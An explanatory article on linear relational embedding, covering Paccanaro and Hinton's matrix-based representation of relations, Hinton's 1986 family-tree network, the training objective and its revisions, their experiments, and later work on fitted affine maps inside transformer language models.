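# Linear relational embedding: representing a relation between two vectors as a matrix and an offset

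## Facts as triples, concepts as vectors and relations as maps

Linear relational embedding represents facts using vectors and matrices. It gives each thing in the facts, such as a person or a city, a vector, which is a list of numbers that specifies a point in a space. It gives each relation a matrix, which moves points in that space. The relation holds between two things when its matrix moves the first thing's point close to the second's. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) introduced the method in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* to fill gaps in a body of facts. A computer learns the vectors and matrices from the relationships listed in a dataset, then uses them to infer relationships that the dataset leaves out.

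In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) examined transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind current chatbots. These models learn by predicting text, and nobody designed them to represent relations as a matrix and an offset. The researchers found that for some relations, the step from subject to answer inside the model comes close to one matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset, but for others they found no such map, even though the model got the answers right. Whether relations in these models are linear therefore depends on the relation and on what one accepts as a test.

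Each fact is written as a triple of the form (subject, relation, object). For example, (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) and (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba) are two triples with the same relation. Paccanaro and Hinton wrote the form as (concept1, relation, concept2). This format suits only binary relations, not relations among three things such as "A is between B and C". It also doesn't represent similarity: as bare symbols, "trumpet" and "tuba" are as different as "trumpet" and "Seattle", and a list of triples doesn't show which facts should resemble each other.

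Vectors can carry that information, because points can lie near each other or share a coordinate. We can expect relations to act on such vectors in a regular way, because real-world relations do not pair things at random. Paccanaro, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts from Relational Data*, gave the example of "has mother", which always leads to someone female and one generation older. If one coordinate holds the generation and another the sex, "has mother" is a rule about coordinates that applies to every person in the data.

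The simplest rules of this kind are linear maps, which multiply the vector s by a matrix W. An affine map also adds a fixed vector b, the offset, so the result is Ws + b. An affine map therefore sends the zero vector to b, whereas a linear map always sends it to zero.

Two coordinates are enough to work an example on graph paper. Let the subject be s = (1, 2), and let W be a quarter turn anticlockwise, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Then

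Ws = (0·1 − 1·2, 1·1 + 0·2) = (−2, 1).

With the offset b = (1, 0), the result is (−1, 1). The result rarely matches a known concept exactly, so the answer is the nearest candidate. Suppose trumpet is at (−1, 2), tuba at (−3, 1) and piano at (2, 1). Their distances from (−1, 1) are 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is trumpet. A small shift can change the answer when the candidates are close together. Without the offset, the computed point is (−2, 1), the distances are about 1.41, 1 and 4, and the answer is tuba.

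Paccanaro and Hinton used this nearest-vector rule with ordinary straight-line distance, and their maps had no offset. Their first example is arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, where counting past 9 starts again at 0. If the ten digits sit 36 degrees apart on a circle, the relation "+3" is a turn of 108 degrees. This turn takes 4 from 144 degrees to 252, where 7 sits. It also handles the wrap-around without special treatment, taking 9 from 324 degrees to 432, which is the same position as 72 degrees, where 2 sits. One matrix therefore represents all ten "+3" facts, and someone who had seen only a few of them could work out the turn and get the rest.

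Choosing the nearest vector also allows for some error, because the map's output only has to be closer to the right concept than to any other. But some vector is always nearest, so the plain rule returns an answer even to a question that has none. Paccanaro and Hinton proposed a cut-off distance beyond which the system would answer "don't know".

### Hinton's network of 1986

The method grew out of an older question about how a neural network should represent a concept. A neural network consists of units, each with a level of activity, and weighted connections between them. The most obvious scheme uses one unit for each thing, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation. The alternative spreads each concept over many units and lets each unit take part in many concepts. A concept is then a pattern of activity, in other words a vector.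 When training adjusts the weights to fit a fact about one concept, it also shifts the network's behaviour for every concept with a similar pattern. This lets the network generalise without any extra mechanism, provided that the patterns are similar in the right respects.

Hinton had tried this in 1981, in a chapter on building semantic networks (diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links) out of simple hardware units. He gave each role in a proposition its own group of units, so "John hit Mary" had one group for the agent, one for the relation and one for the patient. A pattern of semantic features in each group represented whatever filled the role. According to Paccanaro, the chapter showed that such patterns generalise automatically, but Hinton had specified the features by hand and had no satisfactory way to learn them from data.

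*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) addressed how to learn these representations, using two family trees as data. One family is English and the other Italian. Each tree has twelve people, and the two have the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria and James are married and have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Arthur is married to Margaret, and Jennifer to Charles. Twelve relations connect the people in each tree: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece.

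Together the trees yield 112 triples. Hinton's count is 104 because he counted questions, and some questions have two right answers. For example, "Who are Colin's aunts?" is one question, but its answers, Margaret and Jennifer, give two triples. Each of the four grandchildren has two aunts and two uncles, so eight questions have a second answer, and 104 plus 8 is 112. Hinton's *Kinship* (1986), the archived form of the dataset, gives the number of possible pairs of a person and a relation as 288, so most possible questions, such as who Christopher's father was, have no answer in the trees.

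Hinton wanted the network to find the features without hints, so he encoded each name as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Colin's vector has 24 numbers, with the 1 in Colin's place, and the vector for "aunt" has 12. Any two different one-hot vectors of the same length are a distance of √2 apart, so the input contains no information about who resembles whom.

From there the activity passes through the following layers.

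| Layer | Units | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 + 12 | the person and the relation, each one-hot |
| Second | 6 + 6 | a learned code for the person, a learned code for the relation |
| Middle | 12 | combinations of the two codes |
| Fourth | 6 | a learned code for the answer |
| Output | 24 | one unit for each person |

Each unit above the input layer adds up its weighted inputs. If y_i is the activity of unit i below and w_ji is the weight of its connection to unit j, the total is x_j = Σ_i w_ji·y_i. The unit then passes this total through an S-shaped curve, y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−x_j)), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Every layer above the input therefore applies a nonlinear curve to a linear sum. Hinton trained the network with back-propagation, which calculates how the output error would change with each weight and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.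 He trained on 100 of the 104 questions and went through them 1,500 times, after which every right answer had an activity above 0.8 and every wrong one an activity below 0.2.

The network had only six units to represent 24 people, so it could not give each person a separate unit. It was also small enough for Hinton to inspect each weight. Unit 1 separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units did not depend on nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had nearly the same code. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. The training data had no labels for generation or branch, but the network learned these features because they make the answers easy to predict.

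No unit in the person code represented sex, because each of the twelve relations already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), whatever the sex of the first person. Hinton found a relation unit devoted entirely to the sex of the answer, and he remarked that a relation like "spouse" would have pushed the network to include sex in the person code. What such a network encodes depends on what its training questions require, so a missing feature may reflect the questions more than the method.

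Given these codes, the middle layer can work with features rather than individuals. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky give an example in their course slides, *Learning to predict the next word*. If the input person belongs to generation 3 and the relation is to someone one generation up, the answer belongs to generation 2. A few such steps, each narrowing the candidates by one feature, identify a person. A logician would express the same regularities as rules, such as that a mother's husband is a father, and would have to search for them among a vast number of discrete possibilities, whereas the network searches through continuous weights.

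Hinton trained the network twice, from different random starting weights, and tested it each time on the four held-out questions. One run got all four right and the other got three, which is well above chance for a choice among 24 people. Direct correlations between input and output units can't explain this result. A learner that relied on them would have done badly, because the person in a held-out question had never appeared with the right answer in training and had appeared with other answers. The output activities also show what the network was relying on, because in every case it had a slight tendency to activate the right person's counterpart in the other family.

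Still, the evidence consists of eight test answers from two runs in 1986, one with no errors and the other with one. J. R. Quinlan later repeated the test twenty times with FOIL, a program that searches for logical rules, and according to the archived dataset, FOIL got 78 of 80 answers right. In 2000, Paccanaro and Hinton wrote that the old network had trouble when more than four triples were held out of training, and that it usually made one or two errors even with four held out. That error rate is slightly higher than in the 1986 runs, but with so few test questions neither figure can be very exact.

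Their other complaint was that the network codes the same person separately in each role. It has one set of six units for a person in the question and another set of six for a person in the answer, and nothing forces the two codes to agree, so Colin as input and Colin as output may be quite different patterns. As a result, what the network learns about a person as subject does not automatically carry over to the same person as object. Hinton had chosen separate codes deliberately. He argued in 1986 that a memory which has to find propositions from partial descriptions does better with a separate code for each role, because "John as agent" is a more specific cue than "John". He admitted that such a memory also needs some way of recognising John across his roles and cited the 1981 chapter for a mechanism, but did not pursue the question further.

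In the matrix model, each concept has one vector, wherever it appears in a triple. The result of one relation is therefore in the same space as the input to the next, so one can apply the rotation for "+3" and then the rotation for "+1" directly to the result.

The model in which a relation is itself the operation, a matrix with no nonlinearity or offset, dates from around 2000, and Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) still presented it as new in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*. They learn its vectors and matrices together, using an objective that favors matrix-vector products closer to the right concept than to the wrong ones. Readers sometimes trace the model to 1986, which is an understandable mistake because the 1986 paper and a later paper on the model share an author and a dataset, and the later title begins with the whole of the earlier one. The 1986 network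 has no relation matrices. It takes the relation as an input, a pattern over six units, and passes it with the person's pattern through several layers of sigmoid units to produce an answer. For a fixed relation such as "aunt", the network therefore defines a nonlinear map from people to people.

Hinton has also described today's large models as descendants of the 1986 network, which he called a "tiny language model from 1985" in a June 2025 lecture, according to the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, reported a similar talk in which Hinton said he had meant the model as a theory of how people learn what words mean. Hinton gave its size as around 1,000 weights, though the layer sizes in the paper multiply out to only 576 connections. The resemblance is real,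 though limited. Both kinds of network turn symbols into learned vectors, let the vectors interact, and predict the next symbol from the result. The course slides make the same connection, moving from the family trees to Yoshua Bengio's network for predicting the next word.

Unlike a transformer, the 1986 network takes exactly two inputs in fixed slots and supplies a third term, so it cannot handle a sentence of any other form. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton added that transformers have a built-in operation for measuring how similar two vectors are, which the 1986 network lacked. He thought that this operation adds greatly to their power. The resemblance between the two also does not make it more likely that relations inside a language model are linear, because the 1986 network, the supposed ancestor, was not linear.

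### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token from those before it. It first looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. Apart from the S-shaped curve, the connections from 24 inputs to six units in Hinton's network did the same thing, because multiplying a one-hot vector by a table of weights picks out one entry of the table.

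These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden vector. Ten tokens and thirty layers give three hundred hidden vectors, each with perhaps several thousand coordinates.

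The decoder head follows the last layer and is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden vector by this matrix gives every token a score, and the model predicts the token with the highest score. This rule replaces the nearest-vector rule but is closely related to it. The squared distance between a computed point r and a candidate v is |r|² − 2r·v + |v|², where r·v, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is the kind of score a decoder head computes. The first term is the same for all candidates, so if all the candidate vectors had the same length, the nearest would also have the highest score. Their lengths generally differ, so the two rules can disagree.

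Hernandez and colleagues took two hidden vectors from a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the". The subject representation is the vector at the last token of "Miles Davis", at a chosen layer. They used the last token because information flows only from left to right, so this is the first position where the model can combine the whole name. Earlier research suggested that the first layers add facts about the person, including his instrument, to this vector. The object representation is the last-layer vector at the end of the prompt, from which the decoder head produces the first token of "trumpet".

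The computation between these two vectors is long and nonlinear. Still, for the single relation "plays the instrument", one affine map Ws + b might take the subject representation of Miles Davis to roughly his object representation, and do the same for Carol Jantsch and everyone else. Hernandez and colleagues estimated W and b from the model's derivatives at a handful of examples. They described the result as an affine version of Paccanaro and Hinton's scheme and gave each fitted map the same name, linear relational embedding (LRE).

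### Two senses of the name

"Linear relational embedding" now has two senses, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. In Paccanaro and Hinton's sense, the vectors are trained to represent the relations, and each relation is linear because the method requires it. Experiments must test whether the vectors and matrices can fit the known facts and predict the missing ones. In the newer sense, the vectors come from a model trained to predict text, without any training specifically on relations, and a researcher fits a map to them afterwards. "Fitted affine map" is a plainer name for this. Linearity in this sense is a finding about the model that could turn out to be false.

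Another difference is that Paccanaro and Hinton's matrices map a space to itself, while a fitted affine map goes from a middle layer at one token to the last layer at another, where the same person or city may have quite different vectors. A good fit for each of two maps therefore does not guarantee that they can be chained by feeding the output of one into the other. In having these separate representations, the transformer resembles the 1986 network, which used different codes for the person asked about and the person given as the answer.

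## How the vectors and matrices are learned

Linear relational embedding learns only from a list of triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. Each of the N concepts has a vector of n coordinates, and each of the M relations has an n by n matrix R. Paccanaro and Hinton adjust all the vectors and matrices together so that, for as many triples as possible, b is the concept vector nearest to the product Ra, where a is the subject's vector and b is the object's.

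Training adjusts Nn + Mn² numbers for N objects and M relations in n dimensions. Ten digits and nine relations in two dimensions require 20 + 36 = 56 numbers, and Hinton's two family trees in three dimensions require 72 + 108 = 180. Paccanaro started training from small random values, chose n by trial, and found that the exact choice mattered little.

### Why squared distance alone fails

The obvious objective is the squared distance between Ra and b, summed over the triples:

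S = Σ |Ra − b|².

S has a useless minimum. If every vector is zero, every Ra and every b is zero too, so S is zero, its lowest possible value. But all the concepts then have the same vector, so the nearest-vector rule cannot distinguish them.

Training can reduce S simply by shrinking the concept vectors towards zero. If we multiply every concept vector by a number c and leave the matrices unchanged, each Ra and each b scales by c, so S becomes c²S. Shrinking all the vectors by 1 percent therefore cuts S by about 2 percent, even if the matrices capture nothing about the relations. Paccanaro and Hinton found that minimising S almost always took everything to zero.

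Fixing the length of the vectors would not be enough to prevent this, because S is also zero when all the concepts share one non-zero vector and every matrix leaves that vector unchanged. The objective therefore has to keep the vectors of different concepts apart.

### The goodness function

To turn the distances into probabilities, Paccanaro and Hinton imagined that each concept has an average location v and that observations of the concept scatter randomly around it. They then treated Ra as one such observation and asked which concept it came from.

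For the scatter they assumed Gaussian noise (the bell curve), equally wide in every direction, with a variance of ½ on each coordinate. A Gaussian with variance σ² falls off with distance d as exp(−d²/2σ²), so a variance of ½ gives simply exp(−d²). If all concepts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that Ra is an observation of b is

P(b | Ra) = exp(−|Ra − b|²) / Σ_v exp(−|Ra − v|²),

where the sum runs over all the concept vectors, including b. The goodness function adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over the triples, and training maximises it:

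G = Σ (1/K) log [ exp(−|Ra − b|²) / Σ_v exp(−|Ra − v|²) ].

K is the number of correct answers to the question that the triple answers, and for most questions it is 1.

The example with the three instruments shows why this prevents the collapse. The computed point there was (−1, 1), at distances 1, 2 and 3 from trumpet, tuba and piano. The three exponentials are 0.368, 0.018 and 0.0001, so trumpet has a probability of 0.95 and contributes log 0.95 = −0.05 to G. If everything shrank to zero, each instrument would have a probability of ⅓ and the contribution would drop to −1.10. Doubling all the coordinates instead increases the distances to 2, 4 and 6 and raises the probability of trumpet above 0.9999.

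G can therefore keep rising after the right concept is the nearest. In *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, Paccanaro and Hinton noted that learning continues until the right concept is several standard deviations closer than any other, if the data allow it.

For a triple with one right answer, the gradient of log P(b | Ra) with respect to the computed point is 2(b − m), where m is the average of all the concept vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. In the example, the gradient is (0.19, 0.10). It points mostly to the right, even though trumpet lies straight above the computed point, because tuba, the only other concept with a substantial probability, lies to the left. As the probability of b approaches 1, m approaches b and the gradient approaches zero.

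### The link to a language model's output layer

Although G uses distances, it is equivalent to a rule based on dot products. With x for Ra, the squared distance to a candidate v is |x|² − 2x·v + |v|², and the shared term |x|² cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. This leaves

P(b | x) = exp(2x·b − |b|²) / Σ_v exp(2x·v − |v|²).

This is a softmax, the standard rule for turning scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Each score here is twice a dot product plus a bias of −|v|².

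A language model's output layer has the same form, because a softmax turns the decoder head's scores into probabilities. Training raises the log probability of the correct token, just as maximising G raises the log probability of the correct concept.

The bias can change which answer ranks first. The dot products of (−1, 1) with trumpet, tuba and piano are 3, 4 and −1, so tuba, which has the longest vector, would rank first on dot products alone. Doubling the dot products and subtracting the vectors' squared lengths, which are 5, 10 and 5, gives 1, −2 and −7. These scores put trumpet first and rank the three vectors from nearest to farthest.

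Language models usually learn the rows of the decoder head, and any biases, as free parameters. Linear relational embedding is more constrained because it uses a single vector to represent each concept as a subject and as a candidate answer, and to determine the concept's bias. The log-bilinear language model, which Hinton later developed with Andriy Mnih, also scores words by dot products but learns the biases separately.

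### Questions with several answers

A good model should give each of Colin's two aunts a probability of ½. The factor 1/K in G follows from this aim. Paccanaro and Hinton derived it from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a target distribution P and a model's distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q).

Let a question have K correct answers b₁ to b_K. The target gives each of them 1/K and everything else zero, so only the correct answers contribute to the sum:

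KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i (1/K) log[(1/K) / Q(b_i)] = −log K − (1/K) Σ_i log Q(b_i).

K depends only on the data, so training can't change the term −log K. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising (1/K) Σ_i log Q(b_i), which is the amount the question's K triples add to G.

The factor changes how much each question counts relative to the others. Without it, the question about Colin's aunts would count twice as much as the question about his father, because it supplies two triples. The factor doesn't change the best answer to a single question, since splitting the probability equally among the correct answers maximises the sum of logarithms with or without it. With the factor, the question about the aunts can contribute at most log ½ = −0.69, while the contribution of a question with one answer can approach zero.

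The earliest version of the method had no such factor. Paccanaro and Hinton's *Extracting Distributed Representations of Concepts and Relations from Positive and Negative Propositions* explains that this version placed Colin's two aunts nearest to the computed point but could not indicate that both of them, and nobody else, were correct answers.

### Finding the maximum

Paccanaro and Hinton maximised G by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes all the vectors and matrices in a direction that raises G. They mostly used Martin Møller's scaled conjugate gradient method, which bases each new direction partly on earlier steps and sets the step length using an estimate of the curvature. They stopped when successive steps changed the vectors and matrices by less than 10⁻⁴ and G by less than 10⁻⁸. This usually took a few hundred steps.

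For harder problems, Paccanaro and Hinton divided the exponents by a temperature T, so that exp(−d²) became exp(−d²/T), and gradually lowered T during training. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. With T = 9, for example, trumpet, tuba and piano have probabilities of 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19, compared with 0.95, 0.05 and almost zero at T = 1. Distant concepts therefore still influence the gradient, and they found that training was less likely to get stuck in a poor local maximum. They also added a little weight decay, a penalty on large values, because the exponents can cause numerical problems when T becomes small.

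Different starting values led to different solutions, though these nearly always generalised equally well. Some of this variety is unavoidable, because rotating all the concept vectors together and adjusting the matrices to match changes none of the distances, and so leaves G unchanged. The coordinates of a single vector therefore mean little by themselves.

### Ten numbers on a circle

The ten-number problem is small enough that a learned solution can be compared with one built by hand. The concepts are the digits 0 to 9, and the relations are +0, +1 to +4 and −1 to −4, all modulo 10, so counting wraps around from 9 to 0. Nine relations applied to ten digits give 90 triples.

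The hand-built solution places digit k at 36k degrees on the circle described earlier. The matrix for a turn of θ has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), so the matrix for "+3", a turn of 108 degrees, has rows (−0.309, −0.951) and (0.951, −0.309). Multiplying the vector for 4, (−0.809, 0.588), by this matrix gives (−0.309, −0.951), the vector for 7.

Paccanaro and Hinton trained the vectors and matrices on 70 of the 90 triples, chosen at random. Training took 125 steps and 8.2 seconds on a computer of the time. The vectors and matrices then completed all 90 triples correctly, including the 20 left out of training.

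The vectors had about the same length and lay about 36 degrees apart, as in the hand-built circle, but adding 1 was a turn of −108.02 degrees instead of 36. A turn of −108 degrees ends in the same place as one of 252 degrees, which is 7 times 36. The other additions follow the same pattern, so this is the same circle with every number multiplied by 7 modulo 10.

| Relation | Hand-built turn | Seven times that turn | Same turn within half a circle | Learned turn |
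|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 36° | 252° | −108° | −108.02° |
| +2 | 72° | 504° | 144° | 144.02° |
| +3 | 108° | 756° | 36° | 35.98° |
| +4 | 144° | 1,008° | −72° | −71.97° |

If we number the places on the circle anticlockwise, starting with digit 0 at place 0, digit k is at place 7k modulo 10. The digits therefore come in the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. For example, digit 4 is at place 8, and "+3" moves it one place on, to digit 7 at place 9.

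This works because 7 and 10 have no common factor, so multiplying by 7 sends the ten digits to ten different places. Multiplying by 2 would put 0 and 5 in the same place, which would lower G.

Both orders of the digits fit the triples equally well. Multiplying the digits by 7 turns the relation +1 into +7, which is −3 modulo 10, and turns +2 into +4. The nine relations only change places with one another, so both circles give the same G on the full set of 90 triples. Which circle training produces depends on the random starting values. Paccanaro later published a solution with the digits in their ordinary order and a turn of 36.04 degrees for +1. Being neighbours on the first learned circle therefore does not make 0 and 3 more alike than 0 and 1.

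Leaving out 20 triples did little damage because each triple constrains both its relation's matrix and the vectors of its two digits. With 70 of the 90 triples, a relation has on average about eight of its ten. If the concept vectors were already known, two triples whose subject vectors are not parallel would determine a 2 by 2 matrix. The remaining triples help to place the digits. So if (4, +3, 7) is missing, other "+3" triples still determine the rotation, and triples with other relations determine the vectors for 4 and 7.

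The learned matrices differed from pure rotations in one respect, because they also lengthened the vectors. The result of "4 + 3" pointed towards 7 but lay beyond it. To see how this raises G, let all the concept vectors have length r, and let Ra point in exactly the right direction with length ρr. The squared distance from Ra to the right answer is r²(ρ − 1)², and to a wrong answer θ degrees away it is r²(ρ² + 1 − 2ρ cos θ). The gap between them is

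2ρr²(1 − cos θ),

which grows in proportion to ρ. Overshooting moves the result away from the right answer, but it increases the distance from the wrong answers by more.

### The 2001 change to the denominator

A triple means that Ra should equal b. G asks for something weaker, namely that b be more probable than the other concepts, and the overshoot shows that the two can differ. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton traced the mismatch to the denominator. Early in training it is essential, because without it everything would shrink to zero. Once the vectors have moved apart, it is less necessary. They therefore gave it an exponent α and reduced α from 1 towards 0 during training:

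G = Σ (1/K) log [ exp(−|Ra − b|²) / (Σ_v exp(−|Ra − v|²))^α ].

Taking the logarithm separates the two parts. Each triple contributes

(1/K) [ −|Ra − b|² − α log Σ_v exp(−|Ra − v|²) ].

When α is 1, this is the original goodness function. When α reaches 0, only the squared distance is left, so training ends on the objective that fails if used from the start. By then, the vectors may be close to a solution in which every Ra equals its b and the concepts are still distinct. The ten-number problem has such solutions, in which the matrices are rotations and so preserve length. Collapse is still possible, because shrinking lowers S wherever S is above zero. With α at 0, the vectors stop changing only at an exact solution, and the collapsed solution is always one of these.

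For a relation with several correct answers, α must stay above 0. The matrix for "aunt" takes Colin to a single point, which can equal both Jennifer and Margaret only if the two women have the same vector. The matrix for "husband" would then take both women to one point, so their husbands, Charles and Arthur, would also need to have the same vector. While α is positive, the denominator still tends to keep these vectors apart.

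Paccanaro and Hinton reported that the change gave much better generalisation than the original function. On the ten-number problem, Paccanaro trained with the changed function on 45 of the 90 triples and got all 90 right. The 2000 result used 70 triples, but it doesn't show that the original function would have failed with 45. Paccanaro also found that the speed at which α fell was not critical.

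Squared distances are not probabilities, so this version needs a second phase of learning. This phase keeps the vectors and matrices fixed and fits two numbers for each relation: the width of the Gaussians around the concepts, and a radius that sets the probability of "don't know". It needs only a small set of extra questions, some with answers and some without. In 2000, Paccanaro and Hinton fitted these numbers together with the vectors and found that training got stuck more often.

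### A recent distance-based loss

*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses distances, in place of a neural network's usual output layer. It makes the probability of each answer proportional to 1/dⁿ, where d is the answer's distance from the network's last hidden vector and n is now a chosen exponent. With n = 1, distances of 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. Doubling all three distances leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a network can't raise the probability of the right answer just by enlarging its vectors, as it can under the original G. The hidden vector has to move closer to the right answer relative to the others, and the probability reaches 1 when the distance is zero. The 2001 version of linear relational embedding has a similar finite target, since its training ends by aiming for Ra = b.

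Of Baek and colleagues' tests, the closest to Hinton's family trees used an artificial genealogy, a binary tree with 127 members and the relations parent, grandparent and sibling. They compared a multilayer perceptron and a transformer, each trained with the ordinary loss and with the harmonic loss. Only the perceptron with the harmonic loss recovered the tree, judging by plots of the learned vectors along their two main directions of variation. When trained on addition modulo 31, the same kind of network placed the numbers from 0 to 30 on a circle in almost every run. Its vectors had 16 dimensions, which allowed many other arrangements, whereas Paccanaro and Hinton's vectors for the ten digits had only two.

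These networks receive the relation as another input vector and pass it through nonlinear layers, much as the 1986 network did. The results therefore support using distance to choose the answer, but they do not test whether a matrix can represent the relation. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) tested other measures of distance on images and web text, but not on family relations.

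## What the experiments of 2000 and 2001 showed

Besides the ten-number problem, Paccanaro and Hinton tried linear relational embedding on numbers that do not wrap around, on Hinton's two family trees and on a branch of Paccanaro's own family. They usually left some triples out of training and then tested the vectors and matrices on all the triples with the nearest-vector rule.

### Numbers that do not wrap around

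The numbers 1 to 50 and the relations +0, +1 to +4 and −1 to −4 give 450 possible questions. Twenty of them, such as 49 + 3, have answers outside the range, which leaves 430 triples. Paccanaro and Hinton trained two-dimensional vectors on 330 of these triples, and the trained model completed all 430 correctly. In 2001 they changed the goodness function so that its denominator gradually fades out, and they then needed only 143 triples, a third of the total.

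The vectors lay on a spiral, with the smallest numbers nearest the centre. A spiral suits this problem because one matrix can both turn and lengthen a vector. Let M be the matrix for "+1" and v the vector for the number 1. Then 2 is at Mv, 3 is at M²v and 50 is at M⁴⁹v. Each number is a little further round and further out than the one before. The matrix for "+3" is M³, and the matrix for "−1" is the inverse of M, which turns vectors back and shortens them. A circle could also hold the 50 numbers, but the spiral keeps them further apart.

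The spiral continued past 50. The computed points for 48 + 4, 49 + 3 and 50 + 2 almost coincided where 52 would have been, although 52 appeared nowhere in the data. This follows from the formula, which gives M⁵¹v for all three sums.

The task with fifty numbers and wrap-around was harder. Paccanaro and Hinton trained on 350 of the 450 triples, using two-dimensional vectors, and usually found a few errors. The solution they published got 446 triples right.

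Another experiment added multiplication and division by small numbers to the problem without wrap-around. In two dimensions, the best solution found got every addition and subtraction right, but its matrices for multiplication and division sent all the numbers to the origin. In three dimensions, training found a perfect solution. The third dimension made a solution easier to find, but two dimensions are enough in principle. If the number k has the vector (k, 1), the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) adds 3, and the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) doubles k.

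### The two family trees

Paccanaro and Hinton used three-dimensional vectors for Hinton's family trees. They held out 12 of the 112 triples, and the trained vectors and matrices completed all of them correctly. In one test, the held-out triples included both (Colin, aunt, Jennifer) and (Colin, aunt, Margaret), so the training data contained no information about who Colin's aunts were. The model still completed both triples correctly, using a matrix for "aunt" learned from other people's aunts and positions for Colin, Jennifer and Margaret learned from their other relatives.

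Paccanaro and Hinton published the distances for the same question from a separate run, trained on all 112 triples. Jennifer was 1.61 from the computed point and Margaret 1.65. The next closest person was Emma, a grandmother in the Italian family, at 3.06. Under the original goodness function, these distances give Jennifer a probability of 0.54, Margaret 0.46 and the other 22 people together about 0.001. The factor 1/K is meant to produce an even split, and the probabilities for Jennifer and Margaret are close to that.

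With the changed goodness function, they could hold out 28 triples, a quarter of the data, and generally still get all 112 right.

Each Italian's vector was roughly the negative of the English counterpart's. This follows from using a matrix with no offset. If Ra = b, then R(−a) = −b, so reversing all the signs in a solution for the English family gives a solution for the Italian one. An offset c would break this symmetry, because R(−a) + c is not the negative of Ra + c unless c is zero.

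The older methods did worse than linear relational embedding. Hinton's 1986 network, FOIL and a network from Randall O'Reilly's 1996 doctoral thesis all made some errors with only four triples held out. The tests did not all use the same held-out triples, but four is far fewer than the 28 held out for linear relational embedding.

Paccanaro and Hinton compared their method with principal components analysis, which finds the flat subspace closest to a set of points. They turned each triple into a point by joining the one-hot vectors for its subject, relation and object, which takes 60 numbers for a family triple. To answer a question, they tried every possible object and chose the one that put the triple's point closest to the subspace.

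This method worked very well for the digits 0 to 9 without wrap-around. With wrap-around, it never got more than 20 of the 90 triples right, and overall it did much worse than linear relational embedding, probably because the subspace depends only on how often each pair of symbols occurs together. With wrap-around, every relation leads to every digit exactly once, and every digit leads to nine of the ten digits exactly once, so the pairs carry almost no information. Without wrap-around, some pairs never occur. For example, "+4" can never lead to 0, 1, 2 or 3.

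Paccanaro later built a non-linear version of the method, with a hidden layer of sigmoid units. For the family trees, he gave it the same architecture as Hinton's 1986 network, except that training also learned the vectors for the people. After training on 100 of the 112 triples, it completed all 112. Paccanaro attributed the improvement over Hinton's network to the learned vectors. If that is right, some of the advantage of linear relational embedding over Hinton's network probably also comes from learning the vectors, not from linearity.

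### A real family

The branch of Paccanaro's family had 49 people in five generations, and the same 12 relations produced 644 triples. Six dimensions were usually enough to learn this tree. In a low-dimensional solution that Paccanaro and Hinton examined, the model gave 635 correct answers after 2,000 steps of training on all 644 triples.

One coordinate in this solution encoded the generation in an unexpected way. It was negative for the first, third and fifth generations and positive for the second and fourth, and within each group it moved closer to zero from the older generations to the younger. With this code, the matrix for a relation can multiply the coordinate by the same negative number for every generation. If the five values were −16, 8, −4, 2 and −1, for example, "father" and "mother" would multiply by −2, and "son" and "daughter" by −½.

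To test generalisation, Paccanaro and Hinton used ten dimensions and left out up to 100 triples at random. The median number of errors over three runs rose slowly as they left out more triples. However, they counted errors over all 644 triples, and most of these were in the training data, so the error rate on the missing triples must have been higher than the overall rate. In 2001, they trained on 524 triples and reported correct answers to almost all the possible questions.

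### Adding a person or a relation

Paccanaro and Hinton next tested how much data a trained model needs to learn a new item. They trained on the numbers 1 to 15 but left out every triple that contained 10, and the spiral had a gap where 10 belonged. They then added the single triple (10, +1, 11) and continued training. The vector for 10 moved into the gap, and the model completed all the triples correctly, including those never used in training. When they held all the other vectors and all the matrices fixed, this took two steps.

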